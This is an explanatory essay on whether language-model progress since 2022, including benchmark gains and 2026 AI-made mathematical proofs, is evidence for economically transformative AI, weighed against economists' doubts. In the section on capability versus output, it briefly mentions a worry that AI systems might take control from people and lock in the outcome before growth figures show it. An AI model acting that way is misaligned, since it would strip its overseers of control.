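# Is language model progress since 2022 evidence for economically transformative AI?

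## What economically transformative AI means

Forecasters and economists use "transformative AI" to mean artificial intelligence that changes how people live and produce at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the argument about whether such a change is near has centered on language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. They can answer questions, write code and, with tools attached, carry out tasks of many steps. They have improved quickly at exams, mathematics and programming, but their measured effect on productivity remains small. People who accept both facts still disagree about what they are evidence for, partly because different writers use "transformative" to mean different things.

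### An effect, and a very large one

Holden Karnofsky (2016) proposed the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Besides the rough definition above, Karnofsky gave a more detailed one, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that is later credited with a transition of this size. It also qualifies if it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Finally, it qualifies if it is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

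The rough definition names an effect, so no test score can satisfy it. A model could answer every question on every existing exam without meeting the definition if the economy carried on as before. Conversely, Karnofsky wanted the term to cover AI that lacks many human abilities but speeds up a few important sciences enough to change everything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe the machine instead. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people in nearly all domains. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal make the same distinction between terms for outcomes and terms for technology in their 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

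Karnofsky's detailed version blurs that distinction a little, since being able to do most jobs is an ability. But it requires much more than a score, because the work has to be complete, unaided and affordable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the share of human tasks a machine can do is an unreliable measure, because people move on to new tasks, and that we have probably already automated over 80% of what people did in 1800. Karnofsky's version avoids this problem by fixing the list of jobs at 2016.

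Open Philanthropy later published a note saying that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that writers used "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity and for changes on the scale of farming. They proposed "radically transformative AI" for the larger kind. Karnofsky meant that kind, so AI that was only as important as electricity would not meet his definition.

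### Capability, lock-in and output

"We will have transformative AI by 2036" can mean that by then somebody will have built AI able to cause the transition, that the transition will have become inevitable, or that its effects will be visible in world output. These events may be decades apart. Open Philanthropy's note says in a footnote that its forecasts require only that AI has more or less guaranteed the impact, not that the impact has arrived. Similarly, developments up to 1810 may have guaranteed the effects of the industrial revolution when most of those effects still lay ahead.

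Even a single forecaster's definition of transformative AI can describe either AI's capability or its effect on output. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, as defining transformative AI as software that would make economic growth ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition is about capability, since software sitting unused on a server could meet it. A year later, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra told the podcast AXRP that she counted AI as transformative if it made growth ten times faster, which is a claim about output.

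The length of the gap is disputed. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander used "diffusion gap" for the time it takes to release AGI, get it past regulators and fit it to particular uses across society. Alexander gave a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If AGI arrived in 2030, those odds would give it an even chance of spreading through society by 2040. Kokotajlo worried that people would wait for economic output to accelerate before taking the matter seriously. AI systems might take control from people and lock in the outcome before gross domestic product (GDP) accelerates at all, so growth figures would give no warning.

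Much economic writing on transformative AI takes the capability as given. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked authors at a September 2025 conference to assume the technology exists and work out what follows. Their volume can therefore help explain how capability turns into output, but the assumption its authors agreed to make is not evidence that the capability is coming.

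### The size of the change in numbers

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), uses estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. In these estimates, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The ancient figures are very uncertain, but it is clear enough that the first tenfold rise took several thousand years and the second about five hundred. In the richest economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson calls growth in world output "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year, which would be another tenfold rise.

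Such thresholds use the arithmetic of compound interest. If output grows at a yearly rate $g$, it is $(1+g)^T$ times as large after $T$ years. Growing by a factor of $F$ in $T$ years therefore requires a yearly rate of $g = F^{1/T} - 1$, and output doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

| Yearly growth | Output doubles in | Growth factor over 15 years | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
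| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.005 | World output, first passed around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.05 | World output, first passed around 1400 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 | World output, first passed shortly after 1900 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | Doubling income in 15 years |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 | A tenfold rise in 15 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

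In the middle rows, an economy growing 4.7% a year would double its income in 15 years. That is more than twice as fast as the richest countries have grown over the past century, and most people living in such an economy would call the change enormous. But 4.7% is still much closer to the usual growth rate than to 30%. Davidson counts even a rise to 4% a year as part of the "standard story" of future growth.

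Writers also use different growth thresholds. Cotra's report used 20 to 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of Davidson's argument, requires output to exceed 130% of its previous maximum, so that a rebound from a deep slump doesn't count as explosive growth.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same hours and equipment. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after growth in both labour and capital has been accounted for. Economists usually read it as the contribution of technology and better organisation. In the standard accounting,

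$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about a third. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%. Labour productivity has then grown by about 2%, but TFP by only 1%, because the other point came from giving each worker more equipment. The difference matters for AI. A country that fills itself with data centres adds to its capital, and output per hour can rise for that reason alone, before the machines have made anything else more efficient.

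TFP depends on adoption as well as invention, because an invention that nobody uses does not raise it. *Pro productivity policies in the US*, a 2025 paper, attributes American productivity leadership partly to research and partly to how readily firms take up new technology, enter markets and move labour and capital to better uses.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI by TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If TFP ordinarily grows by 1% a year, that means at least 3 to 5%. This would be an extraordinary change, but output would still grow several times more slowly than in Davidson's explosive case. People who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about whether transformative AI is coming, because they define it differently.

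Output is also an imperfect measure of the transition. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?", because economists built GDP around human purposes and an economy full of AI might produce a great deal that serves none of them. GDP also largely misses free digital services and improvements in quality, a gap on which Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz. Mismeasurement could hide a modest gain from AI, but it is much less likely to hide growth of 30% a year.

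### The forecasts of 2021

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These estimates drew on several technical reports, the most substantial of which were Cotra's and Davidson's. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance at at least 10% within twenty years, but added that no data or argument justified confidence about dates.

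Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Rohin Shah's *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter* (2020) lays out the steps. Cotra took the human brain to do the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times that. Larger models need more training examples, and from the observed relationship Cotra estimated that training would take around $10^{30}$ operations, multiplied by the number of seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Most of the uncertainty is in that number, which could be one second or several decades' worth. Cotra then compared the training requirement with the computation a developer could buy, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the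 chance that a developer could buy enough computation to train it by then.

Cotra weighted six versions of this calculation, including one based on the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. She got a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives her report's probabilities as over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

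Cotra's method has held up better than the date it produced. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander traced most of the error to algorithms, which improved far faster than Cotra had assumed. Effective computation, meaning raw computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022. But this correction changes only the date for capability, because Cotra's calculation doesn't include how long firms take to use a model once they can buy it.

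Davidson asked whether economics gives any reason to dismiss dates like Cotra's. The answer rests mainly on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth itself sped up. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richer countries because families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth settled at a steady rate. If AI can replace human labour in both production and research, output can buy more AI systems, which produce more ideas, and the loop resumes. Davidson also argued that growth has risen greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

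However, 30% growth is far outside anything on record, no part of the economy showed signs of it, and a few tasks resistant to automation might hold back all the others. In the best survey Davidson could find, the economists all thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100, although nobody had prompted them to think about AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too. Davidson's argument is about what might happen if AI could replace labour very widely, and it leaves open whether any existing kind of AI is on the way to doing so.

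Very little of the evidence in these forecasts came from language models in use. Karnofsky's table of sources lists a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's computation estimates, base rates for long research efforts, growth history and a study of past AI hype. Karnofsky's account of Cotra's report mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, mainly to compare sizes, describing it as a little smaller than a mouse brain. Experiments on language models did help Cotra estimate how much training data a larger model needs, but they didn't measure what the models could do for an employer. Progress since 2022 is therefore mostly new evidence that the older probabilities did not already reflect.

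### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it was more to be expected under that hypothesis than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

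A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 is odds of 1 to 9. As an illustration, rapid gains on tests might be 90% likely if transformation is coming by then and 60% likely if it is not. Seeing those gains would then multiply the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raise the probability to about 14%. If the gains were only 15% likely without a coming transformation, the odds would be multiplied by 6 and the probability would rise to 40%. The same gains are stronger evidence in the second case because they would have been more surprising if no transformation were coming.

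Cotra reasoned this way about one of the six calculations in her report, which assumed that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If that were right, such a model would already have been affordable or nearly so in 2020, and neural networks should have had major economic uses by then. They had few, which is largely why Cotra gave the calculation a weight of only 5%.

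How strongly progress since 2022 supports transformative AI depends on the alternatives being considered. The hypothesis of no transformation by 2036 includes worlds where language models stopped improving in 2023 and worlds where they became superb at tests but firms took thirty years to reorganise around them. Rapid progress is strong evidence against the first possibility and almost none against the second. It should therefore greatly raise the probability of transformation by 2036 for a forecaster whose main doubt was that models would stall, but hardly change it for one who had always expected slow adoption.

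Separate observations can also overlap as evidence. If one model passes ten exams, multiplying ten likelihood ratios will badly overstate the case, because the training that helped it with one exam probably helped with the rest. Small productivity gains in 2026 count against a transformation only to the extent that one already under way would have produced larger gains by now. Alexander's estimate of the diffusion gap suggests that it might well not have.

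## The case that recent progress points to transformation soon

Many people who build AI, and some who only watch it, think the record since 2022 makes transformation within a decade or so much more likely. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Since 2022 language models have gained broad cognitive ability, quickly and along fairly predictable lines.
2. The gains are continuing.
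3. AI that could do most cognitive work at low cost would transform the economy.
4. Recent progress therefore raises the probability of transformation soon.

Test scores support the first premise. The second rests on how developers now train their models and on what those models did in mathematics in 2026. The third comes from economic theory, and no test score bears on it. The argument also depends on an unstated step between the second premise and the third, that gains will reach most kinds of work. Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that step, because gains could continue for years in some kinds of work without ever reaching most.

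The conclusion is modest as worded, since a rise from 10% to 14% would satisfy it. Most people who make the argument also believe that the rise is large and that transformation is now likely by the 2030s.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stood out for its breadth. One model could draft a contract, explain a joke and write working code. It correctly answered 86% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from 70% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 44% for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) put it below the 69th percentile. OpenAI's comparison group had included many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. Even the lower figure is striking, because nobody had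 trained GPT-4 specifically to pass the exam.

Some of this was predictable. Developers measure a model's "loss", meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and loss falls smoothly as they spend more computation on training. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is the computation, $b$ is negative and $c$ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. Using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But a forecast of loss doesn't tell anyone when a model will pass the bar exam. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for a test of competition mathematics, and the forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022. It was 50%. The "predictable" in the first premise is therefore truer of loss than of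 abilities, which have sometimes arrived well ahead of schedule.

Until 2024 most gains came from larger models and more text. Then OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish most of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025 in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

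Training starts from an ordinary language model and a large stock of problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that comes with tests. The model writes a batch of attempts at each problem, each consisting of some working and a final answer. The program gives an attempt 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the attempts that beat the batch's average and less likely to produce the rest. DeepSeek weights attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, by

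$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one a weight of −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

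The program checks the format of the model's working but ignores the rest, so training can favor whatever style of reasoning leads to right answers. DeepSeek gave its first experimental model, R1-Zero, no human examples of reasoning at this stage. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 16% to 71% during training. Its working grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and the model began to go back and check earlier steps.

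Reasoning models also improve with more computation per answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, solved 12% of the same AIME problems. With one attempt at each problem o1 solved 74%, and with a majority vote over 64 attempts it solved 83%. Repetition helps even more when something can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

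$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 300 attempts with a probability of 95%. This flatters real models, whose attempts at one problem tend to fail for the same reasons. But it explains why a developer can buy results on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check cheaply, much more easily than on work that somebody has to judge.

The method supports the second premise because developers no longer depend only on larger models and more text. It is also a reason for caution about the unstated step, because the training signal comes from tasks with checkable answers, and most jobs include few such tasks.

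### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The four below were designed to be hard for the models available at the time.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Score at launch | Score in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions that a web search does not settle | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 92% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in software projects, with tests to check the repair | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 81% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
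| FrontierMath | Unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers | under 2% (several models, November 2024) | about 40% (GPT-5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists' questions from over a hundred subjects | about 9% (o1, January 2025) | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored about 65% on GPQA's questions, so models outscored them within two years. The results in the last column are a year old, and the newest models are stronger. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that a model it had been training since August 28 had shown "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks.

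*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, argues from how quickly models reach human level on benchmarks. They took until 2015 to do so on benchmarks from 1998, and they have caught up on newer ones faster and faster. The speaker found a related trend compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots", namely the growing length of software tasks that models can finish. The scores cannot justify that belief. Developers also aim at famous benchmarks, which would shorten the catch-up time even if general ability grew at a constant rate. Still, the four tests in the table have little in common, and it would be odd for scores on all of them to rise this much without some broad improvement.

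### Open problems in mathematics

During 2026, models began to solve open mathematical problems in large numbers. These problems had no known answers, whereas the answer to an exam question could be somewhere in a model's training text. One of the solved problems dates from 1946 and is among the many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Many of the new proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows, so people only have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

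The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them in aircraft design and weather forecasting. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. One is to determine whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they do. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

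On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents are language models that use tools in a loop to work through tasks with many steps, and these ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the frictionless solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

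Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The agents used about 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost roughly $6.5 million. This is consistent with the figure of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

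The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out how to build a singularity, the point where the speed becomes infinite, by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their construction needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Many specialists care more about a fluid with no external force, and Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians have proved OpenAI's method can never work for that case. However, the prize rules do allow a force, and OpenAI had assigned separate groups to every official version, so the agents did not choose the easier question themselves. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced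 a stronger solution in November.

OpenAI's release of October 6 is better evidence about cost. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving its model about 4,000 problems. If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs but not all, so the collection as a whole is less certain than the Navier–Stokes result. But a 9% success rate on research problems, at a few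 hours of computation per result, is stronger evidence that models can do such work cheaply than one success that cost millions.

Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had taken for granted. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. There are $2^n$ settings to try. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the time required by any method must grow at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms take time $2^{o(n)}$, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$.

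OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations of the conjecture on October 26. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, describes how OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check its result, and how Williams recruited the two researchers who proposed the conjecture. One of them, Impagliazzo, called the first version "completely unreadable". Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, adds that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only when there are more than $10^{10000}$ switches. That far exceeds the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, so the algorithm has no practical use. The result is strong evidence that models can overturn what experts believe, but it doesn't show that doing so has immediate economic value.

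The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem of all. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to the other complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every $s$ for which the function equals zero has real part $\tfrac12$. This puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate. On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

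The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers accepted the argument. Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages.

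The Riemann hypothesis proof took months of work by an expert who kept steering the model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), drawing on Alpöge's own account, reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires AI to do scientific work unaided, and the proof doesn't show that, however deep it is. The October results come closer because most took only one prompt, but somebody still had to pose the problems.

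### Why the mathematics changed minds

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers and executives, previously gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

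Part of the case is how quickly models have improved. According to Patel, they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. Patel says they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and resolved a Millennium problem in 88 hours a year later. Buckmaster and Alpöge also saw progress speed up. They had worked with AI models on fluid equations for most of a year and made slow progress, until a breakthrough in August 2026 gave them a checked proof within days.

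The results also settled a puzzle that had bothered Patel for years. A language model is trained on text from far more fields than any person has studied. If it understands that text, it should sometimes notice that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why this was not happening. The lack of such discoveries was decent evidence that models could only repeat and rearrange what people had already worked out. If that were true, hundreds of new theorems would be nearly impossible, so the results of 2026 are very strong evidence against it. They are much weaker evidence about whether models will soon be able to do almost any cognitive work or can make discoveries only where a program can check the answer, because we would expect many new theorems in either case.

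The philosopher Toby Ord stresses the second possibility. He argues that models are starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they resolved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He adds that mathematicians want understanding, and value a conjecture largely for the theory that develops around it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, so answering thousands of well-defined questions would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

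To fill in the argument's missing step, Patel claims that a model able to prove theorems can soon do AI research, and that AI research will produce models that can do everything else, such as running a purchasing department. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that current models' weak ability to learn on the job makes them less productive, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. The mathematical results therefore support Patel's dates only to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics. Someone who thinks AI research depends more on judgment, or on slow and expensive experiments, can accept all of these results and still consider them much weaker evidence for those dates.

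### From ability to growth

The third premise, about what would happen if the abilities arrived, rests on standard economics. An extra machine normally adds less output than the one before it, because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit weakens or disappears, and an economy can grow by building more of them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) show that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth once automation goes far enough, and they stress that nothing in the theory keeps growth below 10% a year.

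People in the industry have estimated how fast AI could make the economy grow. Moll and Imas report that Amodei has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s".

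These forecasts differ widely. Growth at Amodei's rates would make an economy four to eight times as large after 15 years. No rich country has grown that fast, but it would still fall short of Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. Aschenbrenner's forecast starts at 30%. Douglas gives no rate, and the phrase Douglas uses can be read in several ways. One doubling over the decade would require annual growth of 7%, and three would require 23%. Moll and Imas take the phrase to mean a doubling every year, which is 100% annual growth.

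All three figures are guesses about how an economy would respond to AI much better than today's, and none comes from measured output. Two of the three people who made them work for a company that sells AI. They could still be right, and insiders may well see new models months before anyone else. But knowing how good the next model is gives them little special insight into how quickly hospitals and building firms will reorganise around it. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario the company labels "extreme".

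Moll and Imas show that someone can accept the first two premises and still doubt that transformation is near. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

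## The case that the economy will change slowly anyway

Moll and Imas's doubts concern everything that has to happen before a capable model affects national income, so another theorem would not resolve them. Since 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a related case that relies less on growth theory and more on the history of technology.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

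According to Moll and Imas, theories that predict explosive growth make five assumptions, often without stating them:

1. Automation is fast and spreads across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

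They argue that all five must hold for growth to reach double digits, but some of the five are much bigger obstacles than others.

AI may not have to automate the whole economy to make it grow much faster. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them. The result surprised the people who ran the model, and it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Still, it suggests that growth could reach double digits even if hospitals and building sites automate far more slowly than the rest of the economy.

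Moll and Imas say that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million new workers. A new employee can walk to the stockroom, sign for a delivery and learn the parts of the job that nobody wrote down. An employer who buys software that does 80% of the same job has to find someone to do the rest and rearrange the work, which slows adoption.

Even if machines take over much of production, GDP may grow much more slowly than automated output. GDP growth is roughly the average of the growth rates of different kinds of output, weighted by how much people spend on each. If automated goods take 40% of spending and grow by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%, GDP grows by about 13%. But automation makes goods cheaper, and people may then spend a smaller share of their money on them. If that share falls to 10%, the same growth rates raise GDP by just under 5% a year.

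The rest of the money would go to things machines cannot fully produce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, such as care or teaching that buyers want a person to provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that such weak links can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) adds that most economic studies of AI cover supply, and few cover what people will want the extra productivity for. The limit on what machines can produce is probably the most serious of the five obstacles, because it could hold growth down even if every firm adopted AI quickly and well. To overcome it, machines would have to take over the messy and physical jobs too.

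The worry about a lack of buyers is weaker in its popular form. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that a heavily automated economy must decline because the people who lose their wages are also its customers. But the money from a firm's sales becomes income for somebody. If wages shrink, profits grow, and the owners can spend or invest them.

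What the owners do with it could matter a great deal. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the difference between those two growth rates depends on how saving responds to automation. A much simpler model shows why saving matters. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines and grows at the rate

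$$g = sA - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that the economy invests, $A$ is yearly output per unit of capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output, $A$ is one third and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 3.3%. To reach 10% with the same machines, the economy would have to invest 45% of everything it makes. Firms are certainly willing to invest at the moment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, expects the American data-centre buildout to be among the largest peacetime investment expansions in the country's history. Yet it has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the money goes on imports.

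Better machines would reduce the need for saving. In the same example, raising $A$ from one third to 0.6 would give 10% growth with only a quarter of output invested. Double-digit growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI can speed up research. According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), it is unknown whether automating AI development would bring a singularity, a steeper trend, a one-time boost or just enough help to sustain the present trend. In one early test, agents achieved at most 15% of the gains from a training method people invented (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

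Cyber incidents are the least convincing obstacle. Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund, warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and lead to a wider loss of confidence. The danger is real, but an economy growing by 10% a year would make up a 5% loss of output in about six months. To keep growth low for a decade, attacks would have to cause new damage year after year, or frighten firms and governments into using AI less.

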